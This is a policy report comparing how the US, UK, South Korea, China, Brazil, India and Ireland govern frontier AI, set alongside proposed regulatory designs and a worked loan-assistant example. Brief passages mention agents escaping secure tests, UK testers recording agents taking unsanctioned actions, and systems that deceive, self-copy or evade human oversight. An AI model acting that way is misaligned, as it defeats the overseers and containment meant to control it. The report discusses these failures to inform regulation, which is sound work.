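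Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a framework on 7 October. According to the committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026), the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, would write enforceable safety standards. Developers could release a covered model only after an independent audit confirmed that it met those standards. This is close to the approval required for drugs and aircraft, and much stricter than the state laws. The standards would also address agents that escape from secure tests, and open-source models would have separate standards.

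Cantwell's framework goes beyond frontier risks more clearly than the other federal proposals. One of its six principles covers "Protections for Children, Support for Workers and Human Oversight of Consequential AI". This principle doesn't yet impose any duties, and a law would have to specify which decisions need human oversight and what a person affected by them could demand. On the same day, a House Democrat released a draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

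On 16 October, Politico published a leaked bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, considers the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it is now. He also worries that a weak law would make Congress feel it had dealt with the problem. Anthropic would have to obey whatever Congress passes, so its draft deserves the same suspicion as OpenAI's 2023 support for licensing.

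On 19 November, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline for another bipartisan bill, the SAFE AI Act. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) calls it "sweeping", but the outline still has to be turned into statutory text.

### One national standard or a federal minimum?

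The case for one national standard is strongest for frontier models. A developer trains one model for the whole country and can't easily make a safer version for Illinois. If states disagree, the strictest large state may set the rule for everyone, including people who can't vote there. Obernolte and Trahan argue in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* that a national framework would also help the United States shape international standards. The federal government also employs the people who know most about nuclear weapons and hostile hackers.

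In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025), who both work for the investor a16z, argue on constitutional grounds that Congress should govern the national market for AI, while states should police harmful uses within their borders. They say a state law can be unconstitutional if it burdens commerce in other states far more than it benefits the state's own residents, even if Congress has not legislated on the subject. Challenges to state laws on this ground are difficult to win. In 2023, for example, the Supreme Court upheld a California law on how farmers raise pigs, although most of the farms were in other states.

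Their division of labour is very similar to the FRONTIER Act's. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) says the bill is meant to avoid a patchwork of state regulations. But the state frontier laws are already much alike, and a company can deal with different reporting deadlines by meeting the shortest. The serious conflicts are between laws on uses, such as Colorado's and California's different tests for when a hiring tool is covered. The bill would leave all of those laws in place. It would give a single set of rules to a handful of AI developers, who probably need one less than an employer that hires in both states.

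Supporters of a federal minimum argue that states act when Congress doesn't. That has been true so far, since three states have passed frontier laws and Congress hasn't passed any. Carson told Roll Call that the June draft would turn "the current floor on state AI legislation" into a ceiling. A minimum would also let states respond if the federal law became outdated. If the 10²⁶ threshold stopped covering the most dangerous models, a state could act within a year, while Congress might take much longer.

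The disadvantage is that fifty states could add fifty sets of requirements, and some might be badly written. Conflicts over reporting are fairly easy to reduce without preemption. For example, SB 53 already allows California to accept incident reports made under a federal law that is at least as strict. Conflicting safety requirements would be harder to resolve, such as when one state required a developer to keep detailed logs that another state's privacy law required it to delete.

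The two camps disagree less than they appear to. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which organised opposition to the June draft, would accept narrow preemption in exchange for a strong federal framework. A reasonable compromise would override state frontier duties only where an equivalent federal duty is in force, and only for companies the federal duty covers. An expiry date like the one in the June draft would make Congress review the arrangement. Supporters of a single standard would still get most of what they want, because the largest developers would follow one set of federal rules.

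### Before the new Congress

By early December 2026, Congress had passed none of these proposals. In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed the FRONTIER Act as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, with another committee due to consider parts of it. Bills that haven't passed expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Unless congressional leaders attach a proposal to a year-end bill, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

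More state law will be in force when the new Congress meets on 3 January. New York's RAISE Act, Colorado's new act and California's rules on automated decisions all take effect on 1 January.

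## How do the United Kingdom and other countries combine them?

Like the US Congress, the British and Brazilian legislatures have yet to pass a frontier AI law. The British government has promised one since 2024, and Brazil's lower house has had a bill covering both models and uses since the end of that year. South Korea regulates both in one statute. China regulates AI services offered to the public, and India relies mostly on existing laws.

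| Country | What triggers a duty | Who enforces it | What has happened so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Mostly the use, under each field's existing law | Existing regulators | No frontier law; in December 2026 a minister rejected mandatory testing |
| South Korea | A high-impact use, or training compute plus two other conditions | Ministry of Science and ICT | In force since January 2026, with a grace period for fines until January 2027 |
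| China | Offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion | Cyberspace Administration of China | In force since August 2023 |
| Brazil | Proposed: a high-risk use, or a general model with systemic risk | Proposed: a coordinating authority and sector regulators | Bill still in committee in July 2026; binding rules for courts and elections |
| India | Mostly existing duties, such as those of online platforms | Existing ministries and regulators | Voluntary guidelines since November 2025; new platform rules in 2026 |

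### Principles and a testing institute in Britain

In a March 2023 white paper, the British government asked existing regulators to apply five principles in their own fields: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and a way to challenge decisions. Parliament didn't make the principles law, so their force depends on powers that each regulator already had. For example, the medicines regulator can treat a triage tool as a medical device, and a rejected job applicant can use equality and data protection law. This approach is close to what Hodan Omaar recommended to the US Congress.

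No existing regulator was responsible for a general chatbot that might help someone make a pathogen. The government built expertise on such risks by founding the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023 to test frontier models. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026), AISI measures dangerous abilities, tries to get past safeguards and studies "human uplift", meaning how much a model adds to what a person could already do. For biological weapons, uplift matters most, since a model that only repeats a textbook adds little. Across twenty jurisdictions, Schwab and colleagues found uplift testing in only one other document, the EU's code of practice.

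But companies choose which models to submit, and AISI can't order them to change anything. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) warns that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access before release or disclosure of incidents. Voluntary cooperation also doesn't settle what happens when AISI thinks a model is unsafe and its developer disagrees.

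Government testers also have containment problems. In July 2026, the month of the attack on Hugging Face, AISI disclosed 19 events, across ten evaluation runs, in which agents took unsanctioned action. A law that sets containment standards for developers' tests should probably cover government tests too.

### The postponed frontier bill

In its 2024 election manifesto, Labour promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. After winning, its government repeatedly postponed the bill to introduce them. By October 2026, ministers were still struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should address, according to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026).

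That month the government tried a narrower approach, using a cybersecurity bill already before Parliament. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) said the government would explore changes to protect hospitals, utilities and other essential services from AI risks, including systems that evade human oversight. The government also wanted a way to identify and report near misses, which most incident laws don't cover. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reported that ministers tabled an amendment on 19 October, with consultation and secondary legislation to follow. Smith's *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026) objected that the new clause would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products.

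The Commons committee wanted much more. Its report of 18 November lists ten gaps in British law, including weak protection for whistleblowers and the lack of any power to demand access to a model, require incident reports or stop a release. The committee also suggests that Britain may need several kinds of law together, including a duty on developers to prevent harm and a set of digital rights for the people affected. This combination would be hybrid oversight, although the committee doesn't use the term.

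On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a law requiring independent tests of frontier models. He told the BBC that Britain could lose access to technology developed overseas if it acted alone (Business Quarter, *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*, 2026). He spoke after a week of warnings about AI from MI6 and the prime minister (Constantin, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, 2026).

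Reynolds has a point about tests that a model must pass before release, because a developer could launch in Britain a few months late, or not at all, and lose far less than it would by leaving the EU. The argument is much weaker for most of the other gaps the committee identified. A company is unlikely to withhold a model because British employees could report dangers safely, or because it had to send AISI an incident report that it already sends to the EU.

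### Two triggers in one Korean statute

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. The first trigger for its requirements is a high-impact use of AI, such as screening loan or job applicants. Companies must then manage the risks, keep a person in charge and tell people about the AI.

The second trigger depends on the model itself. The act requires risk assessment and risk management for a model that meets all three conditions in its enforcement decree. As Schwab and colleagues describe them, the model must have been trained with at least 10²⁶ operations of compute, count as state of the art, and meet a threshold for the severity of its risks.

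Korea's decree covers a narrow category of models. It leaves out a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, which the EU presumes to pose systemic risk. A model above 10²⁶ operations can also fall outside the category once it is no longer state of the art, which avoids regulating more and more outdated models. The severity condition is harder to defend, because a developer may have to assess a model's risks to find out whether the act requires that assessment.

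The act's duties for models also differ in content from those in the American frontier laws. Schwab and colleagues found that the act mentions risks to infrastructure, public health, fundamental rights and financial stability, but does not specifically mention weapons of mass destruction or loss of control. It also does not create a channel for reporting serious incidents. Korea's financial supervisor asks banks and other financial companies to report AI incidents that might become systemic, but its guidelines are voluntary and set no penalty. In the summer of 2026 the government was consulting on a notice for developers above the compute threshold, which might fill part of the gap.

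The rules on uses have caused more trouble so far. 김 (2026), in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*, reports an example from Kang Ji-won, a lawyer who spoke at a policy seminar in Seoul:

1. A bank builds its own AI system and uses it to decide on loans.
2. The act applies to businesses that "provide" AI products or services.
3. The bank could argue that it provides loans and only uses the AI internally, so the act doesn't apply to it.
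4. On that reading, the bank wouldn't have to tell applicants about the AI, and they would be less likely to challenge a refusal.

Kang said only that the law should rule out this reading, not that the reading was correct. The case matters because loan screening is one of the uses the act is meant to cover. Kang also found it unclear whether the high-impact category includes insurance pricing, automated investing or personnel decisions after hiring. It is also unclear how much an AI's score must influence a person's final decision, a question disputed in Colorado as well.

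By late September, the government's support desk had received 461 online enquiries from businesses, 212 of them about transparency duties such as labelling AI-generated content, according to 조 (2026), in *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*. This suggests that even the simpler duties need detailed guidance.

The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), which might worry a small recruitment firm but would hardly matter to a frontier developer. The ministry isn't imposing fines during the grace period, which ends in January 2027. On 8 December the newspaper ETNews reported that the Korea Enterprises Federation, which represents employers, wanted a longer grace period because the detailed criteria still weren't settled. Start-ups and other small companies said they weren't ready.

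Legislators are already trying to change the act. 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, counted nine amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August. One would let the state designate models that seriously threaten national security or public safety, which would add a route like the European Commission's power of designation. Another would extend the high-impact category to AI that assigns work to employees. According to a later ETNews report, a study group convened by the ministry has drafted narrower changes that would tidy up the act's terms, keep regulation of general-purpose AI to a minimum and leave agents under the current law.

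### Registration in China

Unlike the other four countries, China has frontier developers, but its main AI rules cover services. The Interim Measures, in force since August 2023, apply to companies that offer generative AI services to the public in mainland China. If a service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, the company must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. Companies normally do this before launch, so in practice it works much like a licence.

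The service triggers the assessment, but the assessment examines the model's training data and answers. A technical standard from February 2024 lists 31 risks, including subversion, discrimination, infringement of other people's rights and unreliable answers. The company puts together at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. A national standard with a similar list replaced this standard in November 2025.

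None of the 31 risks is specifically about helping someone build a weapon or losing control of a model. The standard mentions these dangers only in its introduction, which tells companies to watch for systems that deceive people, copy themselves, or help with malware or biological and chemical weapons. A government-backed safety framework, revised in September 2025, discusses loss of control and weapons in more detail, but companies don't have to follow it. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, calls for stronger monitoring of AI risks but doesn't set a compute threshold or require specific tests.

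The Interim Measures also exempt research and development that a company doesn't offer to the public, so they wouldn't cover an agent that escaped from an internal test, although China's laws on hacking might. They also don't protect people abroad who download a Chinese model's weights, which matters more now that the best open-weight models are Chinese. China's system shows that a government can require pre-release checks on a large scale. But those checks were designed mainly to control content, so they are weak evidence about whether similar checks would prevent a catastrophe.

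### Brazil's bill and India's existing laws

Brazil's Senate passed Bill 2338/2023 in December 2024. The bill would impose duties for both high-risk uses of AI and general-purpose models with systemic risk. The data protection authority would coordinate a national system in which sector regulators keep their powers. The bill was still in committee in the lower house on 30 July 2026, when Schwab and colleagues closed their dataset.

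Other Brazilian authorities had already made their own rules. Electoral rules from 2026 apply to people who distribute AI-generated campaign material. The National Council of Justice, which governs the courts, requires them to have impact assessments of their AI audited and to report harmful incidents involving generative AI within 72 hours. It can order corrections if they don't. Outside the EU, Schwab and colleagues found no other reporting rule that specified a recipient, a triggering event, a deadline and a consequence. This reporting rule binds only the courts, so neither a hospital that used the same model nor the model's developer would have to report anything under it.

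India has chosen not to pass a general AI statute for now. Its AI Governance Guidelines, published in November 2025, rely on existing laws and regulators and recommend that a person approve critical actions by autonomous systems. They also propose a national database of AI incidents, with no penalties for reporting. This responds to the worry that mandatory reporting makes companies disclose less, though a company could still leave out its most embarrassing incidents.

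Schwab and colleagues counted nine relevant Indian documents, only one of them binding. The binding one is a 2026 amendment to the rules for online intermediaries such as social media platforms. A platform that breaks the rules on AI-generated material can lose its "safe harbour", which normally protects it from lawsuits over what its users post. The rule can work against a fake nude picture, because a platform can remove it, but it doesn't address a dangerous ability in the model. A committee's proposals for testing AI in Indian finance are still only proposals.

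### Twenty jurisdictions, provision by provision

Schwab and colleagues wanted to know what countries without a frontier developer had actually enacted. Their sample has 19 countries and territories, including the United Kingdom, South Korea, Brazil, India, Japan and Kenya, plus the EU. It leaves out China and the United States. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, the researchers read laws, guidance, strategies and bills in full and coded them as follows:

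1. They kept a document if it defined general-purpose AI or a type of it, such as generative AI, or if it responded to risks specific to such models. Provisions on loss of control or weapons of mass destruction always counted.
2. They looked for provisions in four areas: assessing systemic risk, testing models and checking claims about them, prohibitions and their monitoring, and reporting serious incidents.
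3. They normally made one record for each section of a document, noting who had the duty and how much legal force it had.
4. If a full search found nothing in one of the four areas, they recorded a confirmed absence.

This produced 101 documents with 382 provisions, and 205 confirmed absences. Only 85 of the provisions, or 22%, were in binding law. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions had no binding provision of their own, and the EU and Brazil together had more than half of the total.

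Of the 101 documents, 25 covered a single sector. They contained 97 provisions and came from ten jurisdictions, including the United Kingdom, South Korea, Brazil and India. The other ten jurisdictions had only documents that applied across sectors. Finance had the most sectoral provisions (21), followed by digital services (17) and criminal law (12).

Schwab and colleagues conclude that regulating by sector is faster and more enforceable but covers less. Their best example is finance, where regulators have some way to enforce 15 of the 21 provisions, even though none of the five documents is a statute. Supervisors didn't need a new law because they already had power over banks. A bank that ignores its supervisor's guidance can expect questions at the next inspection, and in the United Arab Emirates it risks losing its licence.

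But it has no such power over the company that trained the bank's model. Only 25 of the 97 sectoral provisions put a duty on developers, and only four of those, all unenforceable, involve examining the model itself. Sectoral rules also tend to keep their old triggers, so a bank that must report data breaches and service outages may have nothing to report when its AI model wrongly refuses thousands of loans.

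The one-quarter figure probably understates how much countries rely on sector law. A British applicant can challenge a biased hiring tool under the Equality Act, but the data don't include that act because it isn't about general-purpose AI. The counts also depend on drafting, because a rule divided into five sections produces more records than the same rule in a single section. The coding scheme draws partly on the EU's AI Act, which helps explain the EU's high score.

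Whether a provision is legally binding can also be a poor guide to how companies treat it. Japan had no binding provisions, but an expert told the researchers that companies there understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". The study recorded what the documents require and didn't examine whether anyone complies.

### Can a country regulate models built elsewhere?

The policy writer Anton Leicht, whose argument Schwab and colleagues discuss, thinks countries without frontier developers should concentrate on how people deploy AI. He points out that the EU has repeatedly delayed parts of its act, and he doubts that foreign rules can constrain American developers. Most of the countries in the mapping already concentrate on deployment, and only the EU and South Korea impose a duty based on a property of the model itself.

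A country's influence over foreign developers depends largely on whether they would change a model for everyone to satisfy that one market. They can meet documentation requirements without doing so, by writing detailed documents for Europe and publishing less elsewhere. But a requirement to change the model itself, such as through safety training, could affect all its users. Large markets therefore have some influence, and smaller countries could gain more by adopting compatible requirements. South Korea's ministry has not begun to impose fines, so it is too early to tell from its example whether a single smaller country has any influence.

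The British experience supports building expertise early, whatever a country decides about new laws. Without AISI, Parliament would know less about what frontier models can do and whom to hire to regulate them. Eleven jurisdictions in the mapping have a body that evaluates AI models, but only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds. Giving AISI a right to see models and incident reports would be a much smaller step than creating a licensing agency.

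Brazil's experience suggests that a country can act on AI before it passes a comprehensive law, since its courts and electoral authorities did so while the general bill was stuck. The danger is that the resulting rules will be unrelated and leave out anyone without an active regulator. South Korea already has a general law, the Basic Act, and is trying to prevent this problem by getting ministries to follow a common approach based on it when they write their own AI laws, ETNews reported in November.

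None of these countries can yet show that its arrangement has reduced harm. China's rules are the oldest of the five, but its count of registered services (346 by March 2025) measures compliance rather than safety. To learn more, a government would have to compare outcomes before and after a rule takes effect. South Korea could do this for loans by recording refusals, successful challenges and differences between groups at banks that use AI. It would need to start before the first fines to have a useful baseline.

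## How can a central AI body and sector regulators share the work?

South Korea's ministries need a common approach because each regulates AI in a different field. Most governments have this problem, whatever laws they pass. A financial supervisor understands lending but may have nobody who can examine a language model, and an AI institute's experts may know nothing about lending. One common solution is a hub-and-spoke arrangement, in which a central body supplies expertise and coordination while sector regulators make and enforce rules in their own fields. There are several alternatives, which differ mainly in who can order a company to do something.

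### What each kind of body does well

A central body can do some jobs once that every regulator would otherwise have to do for itself:

- It can test models. Few people know how to do this well, and tests for help with weapons or hacking may require security clearances.
- It can hold confidential information. Developers will probably hand over test results more readily to one secure office than to fifteen regulators.
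- It can write common definitions, so that a bank and a hospital don't need different documents about the same model.
- It can lend specialists to a regulator that sees only two or three difficult AI cases a year.
- It can collect incident reports. A medical regulator and a banking supervisor may each see one odd failure without realising that the same model caused both.
- It can settle conflicts, for example over which authority leads an investigation.

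Sector regulators are better than a central AI body at judging whether a decision was acceptable. A central tester could find that a loan assistant refuses more women than men, but a financial supervisor is more likely to know whether differences in income explain the gap, and it already has power over the bank. AI is also often only one part of a product. A lift's control software can fail, but so can its cable, so it makes sense for the same inspector to check both.

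Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2025), in *ADAPT Centre Contribution on Implementation of the EU AI Act*, weighed these advantages for the Irish government. They thought a single authority could build expertise and give companies one place to go. Spreading the work among existing regulators would give better access to knowledge of each sector but make coordination harder.

| Design | Who sets the detailed rules | Who can order a company to act |
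|---|---|---|
| Single AI agency | The agency | The agency |
| Hub and spoke | Sector regulators, with the hub's help | Sector regulators |
| Ireland's version of hub and spoke | Mostly the EU | Some fifteen authorities, each in its own field |
| Stronger existing agencies | Existing agencies | Existing agencies |
| Industry body under federal supervision | The industry body, with an agency's approval | The industry body or the agency |
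| Licensed private regulators | Private firms, to meet outcomes the government sets | Private firms, under a government licence |

### One agency, or a hub with spokes?

Spain was the first EU country to set up an agency specifically to supervise AI. With a single agency, everyone knows whom to contact. But that agency would still have to share work with sector regulators. A medicines regulator, for example, would need to decide whether a surgical robot was safe. The case for a single agency is much stronger for frontier developers, because they have no sector regulator. In the EU, the AI Office supervises general-purpose models.

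Representative Jay Obernolte, later a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, said on 5 February 2026 that he was working on a "hub and spoke" framework for the United States. He contrasted it with the EU's "centralized" approach (Whitford, 2026, *US Representative Obernolte calls for 'hub and spoke' AI legislation*). The hub would be the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which has kept an inventory of testing methods and standards since the Biden administration. According to MeriTalk, Obernolte wants CAISI to turn this work into a "regulatory toolbox" for sector regulators. For example, the Food and Drug Administration might use a CAISI test of whether a triage tool works equally well for different groups of patients, and decide for itself what result is good enough.

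Obernolte overstates the contrast with Europe, because EU law also leaves most uses of AI to national authorities. He also wanted to combine the toolbox with preemption of some state laws, but a central body can work without preemption.

The Confederation of British Industry (CBI) proposed a weaker hub in early 2023. It liked the government's plan to rely on existing regulators but feared "regulatory overlap, fragmentation, and regulatory complexity". Pinsent Masons, a law firm with a lawyer on the CBI's working group, describes a hub that would publish guidance on definitions, risk and liability, and run a forum where businesses could raise concerns that no existing regulator clearly covered. The CBI didn't want the hub to have a basis in statute or any enforcement powers, so nobody would have to act on those concerns.

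Alex Engler, then at the Brookings Institution, made almost the opposite proposal in 2023. He wanted Congress to strengthen existing agencies by letting them demand data and documents when investigating critical algorithms in their own fields, and write rules for the most important ones. An agency with an excellent test still needs the legal right to run it, which these powers would provide and Obernolte's toolbox can't. But every agency would need its own experts, and there might still be no agency responsible for a model that helps someone with a pathogen. Engler's powers and Obernolte's toolbox would work better together than either alone.

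### Ireland's fifteen authorities

Ireland has put a version of hub and spoke into law. In March 2025 its government chose what it calls a distributed model and named eight public bodies to enforce the EU's AI Act. By September there were fifteen, including the Central Bank, the Data Protection Commission, the medicines regulator, the Workplace Relations Commission and the Commission for Railway Regulation. *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026* (Lynch and Davis, 2026), a briefing for the Irish parliament, lists them all.

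A second list names nine bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as the Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission. These bodies can demand the documents that the EU's act requires for high-risk systems. Two bodies are on both lists, so there are 22 in all. Many will rarely handle an AI case. The marine survey office, for example, will probably have much less to do than the Central Bank.

The hub is a new AI Office, Oifig IS na hÉireann. The law that created it received the president's signature on 21 July 2026. Its first chief executive, Paul Byrne, came from the Medical Council, and the government expected the office to start work by 2 August, according to the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *AI Office of Ireland established under the AI Regulation Bill 2026* (2026). The Oireachtas' *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Act 2026* (2026) gives the office several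 of the central jobs listed above:

- It helps the other authorities get technical, legal and regulatory expertise, and supports their joint investigations.
- It keeps a register of serious incidents and of any banned uses of AI in Ireland.
- It runs a forum where the authorities exchange information.
- It takes complaints from the public and can pass them to the right authority, or to the EU's AI Office.
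- Its staff commit an offence if they disclose confidential information without permission, but they may share it with another public authority so that the two can cooperate.

Enforcement stays with the sector authorities. They can demand a provider's training and test data, and a provider that refuses commits an offence. They can also prohibit products, seize unsafe ones and start proceedings that lead to fines. The AI Office coordinates the authorities "to encourage consistent implementation", but its listed functions don't include overruling one that does nothing.

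Any two authorities can sign an agreement to share information and let one stand back while the other deals with a matter. Signing is voluntary, but these agreements should reduce duplicated investigations. It will take time to find out whether the system works, because most of the duties these authorities will enforce don't begin until December 2027.

### An industry body with a government supervisor

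The United States has often let an industry regulate itself under a federal agency's supervision. The best-known example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for brokers while the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises it. Electricity grids and horse racing have similar arrangements.

Google proposed a body like this for frontier AI in June 2026, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, did the same in July. Bloomberg then reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop a plan for one that would report to the SEC. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, gives the most detailed account of how it could work. He had proposed the idea in April, so he is arguing for his own design:

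1. Every company that maintains a model trained with at least 10²⁶ operations must follow the body's rules. Foreign companies must comply too but can't vote.
2. The body's technical staff draft rules and its board approves them. They take effect only if the supervising agency agrees. The agency can also ask for a rule by a deadline and write its own if the body's answer is inadequate.
3. Examiners audit developers throughout a model's life. A model must pass safety tests before its developer deploys it, even if only the developer's own staff will use it.
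4. A developer that disputes a finding can appeal to the board, then to the agency and finally to a federal court.

Thomas wants this to replace improvised government action. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that forced the company to disable it, then lifted them after informal negotiations.

He prefers a private body to an ordinary agency for two main reasons. The private body could pay AI engineers about $1 million a year, which he takes as the going rate, and Congress doesn't let civil servants earn that much. Its board would also be harder for a president to control, now that presidents can remove the heads of independent agencies at will. A levy on companies that supply computing power would fund the body, so no single developer could threaten to withdraw its funding.

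Thomas accepts that Congress could in theory give a government agency the same advantages. He thinks it won't, because it never has.

Industry capture is the obvious danger. Thomas would have independent board members outnumber industry members by two or three, much like FINRA's board, which has 12 public governors and 10 from industry. But a new independent member would need majority support from both the industry and the independent members. Thomas thinks this would produce members both sides respect. It would also let developers block anyone they expected to be tough on them, which seems a serious flaw. The supervising agency could veto candidates but couldn't appoint anyone the industry members had rejected.

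The central body's rules would cover catastrophic risk. It could therefore be one part of a larger system, but it wouldn't replace the regulators who oversee lending or medical care.

### Private regulators that compete for customers

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) proposes using several private regulators instead of one. The government would decide what outcome it wanted, such as a low rate of fraudulent transactions or no unjustified discrimination in hiring, and license firms that could show they achieved it. Banks, employers and other companies would have to buy the services of a licensed firm, which could set requirements, monitor compliance and penalise violations. Clark works at Anthropic, which could become a customer of these firms.

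Hadfield and Clark think a regulatory market would solve two problems. Governments find it hard to turn legal goals into technical requirements for AI. Industry bodies can write the requirements, but nobody elected them to decide how much risk the public should bear. In a regulatory market, elected governments would set the goals, and competing firms would invest in better ways of checking whether those goals are met.

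The weakness is that companies would choose and pay their own regulators, and might prefer lenient ones. Hadfield and Clark would address this by having the government audit the private regulators against the outcomes it had set. That could work for fraud, because a government can count fraudulent transactions, but it would work less well for catastrophes. If a private regulator's customers had never caused one, the government would have no quick way to tell whether the regulator was good at its job or just lucky.

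California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let developers seek certification from a state-approved private body. Certification would have been voluntary, but developers that got it would have gained some protection against lawsuits over injuries and property damage. A developer that expected few lawsuits would have had little reason to apply.

### Reaching the company behind the bank

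Sector regulators outside banking also often lack power over AI suppliers. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* gives the example of Ofcom, which regulates online platforms in Britain. Ofcom could investigate whether the social network X had dealt with the risk of users seeing illegal AI-generated images, but it had no power to investigate how the separate Grok service created such images.

Contracts are one way round this. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates conduct in British finance, has rules for firms that outsource IT. A firm must make sure that its supplier discloses any development that could seriously affect the service, cooperates with the regulator and gives access to relevant data and premises. Cloud companies responded by offering special terms to financial firms. AI suppliers could do the same, but they may resist making promises about agents whose actions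 they can't predict. A small lender also has little bargaining power with a frontier developer.

Britain has had a more direct method since 2025. The Treasury can designate a supplier as a "critical third party" if a failure or disruption of its services could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The supplier must then assess itself every year, test how it would cope with various scenarios and take part in incident exercises, and financial regulators review it annually. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, published in July 2026, predicted that the major AI providers would be designated by the end of that year.

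This regime suits a problem that no single bank can see. If many banks use the same model, their systems may all make the same mistake or sell the same asset at once. A House of Commons committee has recommended stress tests for AI in finance for this reason. But the regime is mainly about keeping services running, so it may not catch a model that runs reliably but produces unfair loan decisions.

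Most of the likely suppliers are also foreign. British regulators plan to cooperate with a supplier's home regulators, which may achieve little if those regulators have no similar rules. The British regulators may also lack the expertise to combine what they learn from dozens of banks and several suppliers. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* suggests that the law might require the suppliers to do this analysis, since their staff know most about the technology. This might be practical, but the suppliers would be judging the risks of their own products. Microsoft, which funded the research, sells AI services to banks.

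### A flawed update to a loan assistant

Suppose a bank rents a frontier model from its developer and uses it to build an assistant that reads loan applications and recommends decisions. The developer then updates the model, and the assistant starts to treat gaps in employment more harshly. Before the update, it recommended refusing 20% of men and 20% of women with similar finances. Afterwards, it recommends refusing 26% of the women, many of whom have taken time off to raise children.

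If 500 men and 500 women apply each month, that means 30 extra refusals for women. The bank could easily miss them, because chance alone could produce a gap of about five percentage points in a month. Across ten such banks, chance would rarely produce a gap of even two points, so whoever can combine their figures will find the flaw much sooner.

The table shows what would happen under three designs. The Irish column assumes that the EU's high-risk duties have begun, and the others assume that a legislature has adopted the proposal.

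| | Ireland's authorities | FINRA-style body | Licensed private regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who learns of the flaw | The bank or a rejected applicant, then the Central Bank and the AI Office | The bank and its usual supervisor; the industry body might never hear of it | The private regulator, if it samples the bank's decisions automatically |
| Who can test for it | The Central Bank, for the assistant; the EU's AI Office, for the model | The bank's supervisor, for the assistant; the industry body, for the model | The private regulator, for the assistant |
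| Who can order a fix | The Central Bank can make the bank act; the EU's AI Office can make the developer act if it has broken a duty | The supervisor can make the bank act; the industry body can make the developer act if it has broken the body's rules | The private regulator can penalise the bank, but not the developer unless the developer is also a customer |

In Ireland, the bank would have to stop using the assistant once it had reason to think there was a risk. Unlawful discrimination can count as a serious incident, so the Central Bank would also have to tell the equality commission and send a copy of the report to the Irish AI Office. The commission could ask the Central Bank to arrange a test. But if the developer had documented its model properly and managed its systemic risks, it might not have broken any rule. The EU's AI Office would then have no obvious ground for ordering changes.

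The FINRA-style body would have the best access to the model but probably the least interest in this flaw. Its examiners might have tested whether the updated model would help with cyberattacks and found nothing wrong. The bank's supervisor could send its findings to the examiners, but Thomas's design doesn't set up a channel for this.

A private regulator could notice first. Hadfield and Clark imagine one that builds its own AI tools and requires banks to let it sample their transactions and regularly audit their AI systems. If it served all ten banks, it could compare them within days. But the government might not find out until it next audited the private regulator, unless the licence required prompt reports.

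Under all three designs, somebody can stop the bank from using a faulty assistant, but it is much less clear that anyone can make the developer repair the model. Stopping the bank protects its own applicants but doesn't help a landlord or an employer whose screening tool runs on the same update. British financial regulators could raise the flaw with a designated supplier, but they would have to link it to the stability of, or confidence in, the financial system.

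Two rules would help under any of these designs without adding much work. The first would require developers to warn business customers before a significant update and keep the old version available for a few months, so that a bank, for example, could compare the two and go back if necessary. The second would require incident reports to name the model and its version. Without those details, the AI Office's register might contain a complaint about loans and another about tenancies, with nothing to show that they had the same cause.

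### Do regulators have the people?

Much of the evidence on regulators' skills is indirect and discouraging. By July 2026 the guidance on AI from Britain's data protection regulator still covered only systems that predate generative AI. Ofcom, the FCA and the data protection regulator were all still researching or consulting on guidance for autonomous AI, according to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*. In February 2024 the British government set aside £10 million to help regulators build AI skills, but a House of Commons committee called the sum insufficient that May.

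Testing for unfairness is a newer skill than testing machines for safety. Lewis and colleagues say that experience of checking products against fundamental rights is "extremely rare". Ireland's equality commission may therefore understand discrimination well but still need help designing a test for it.

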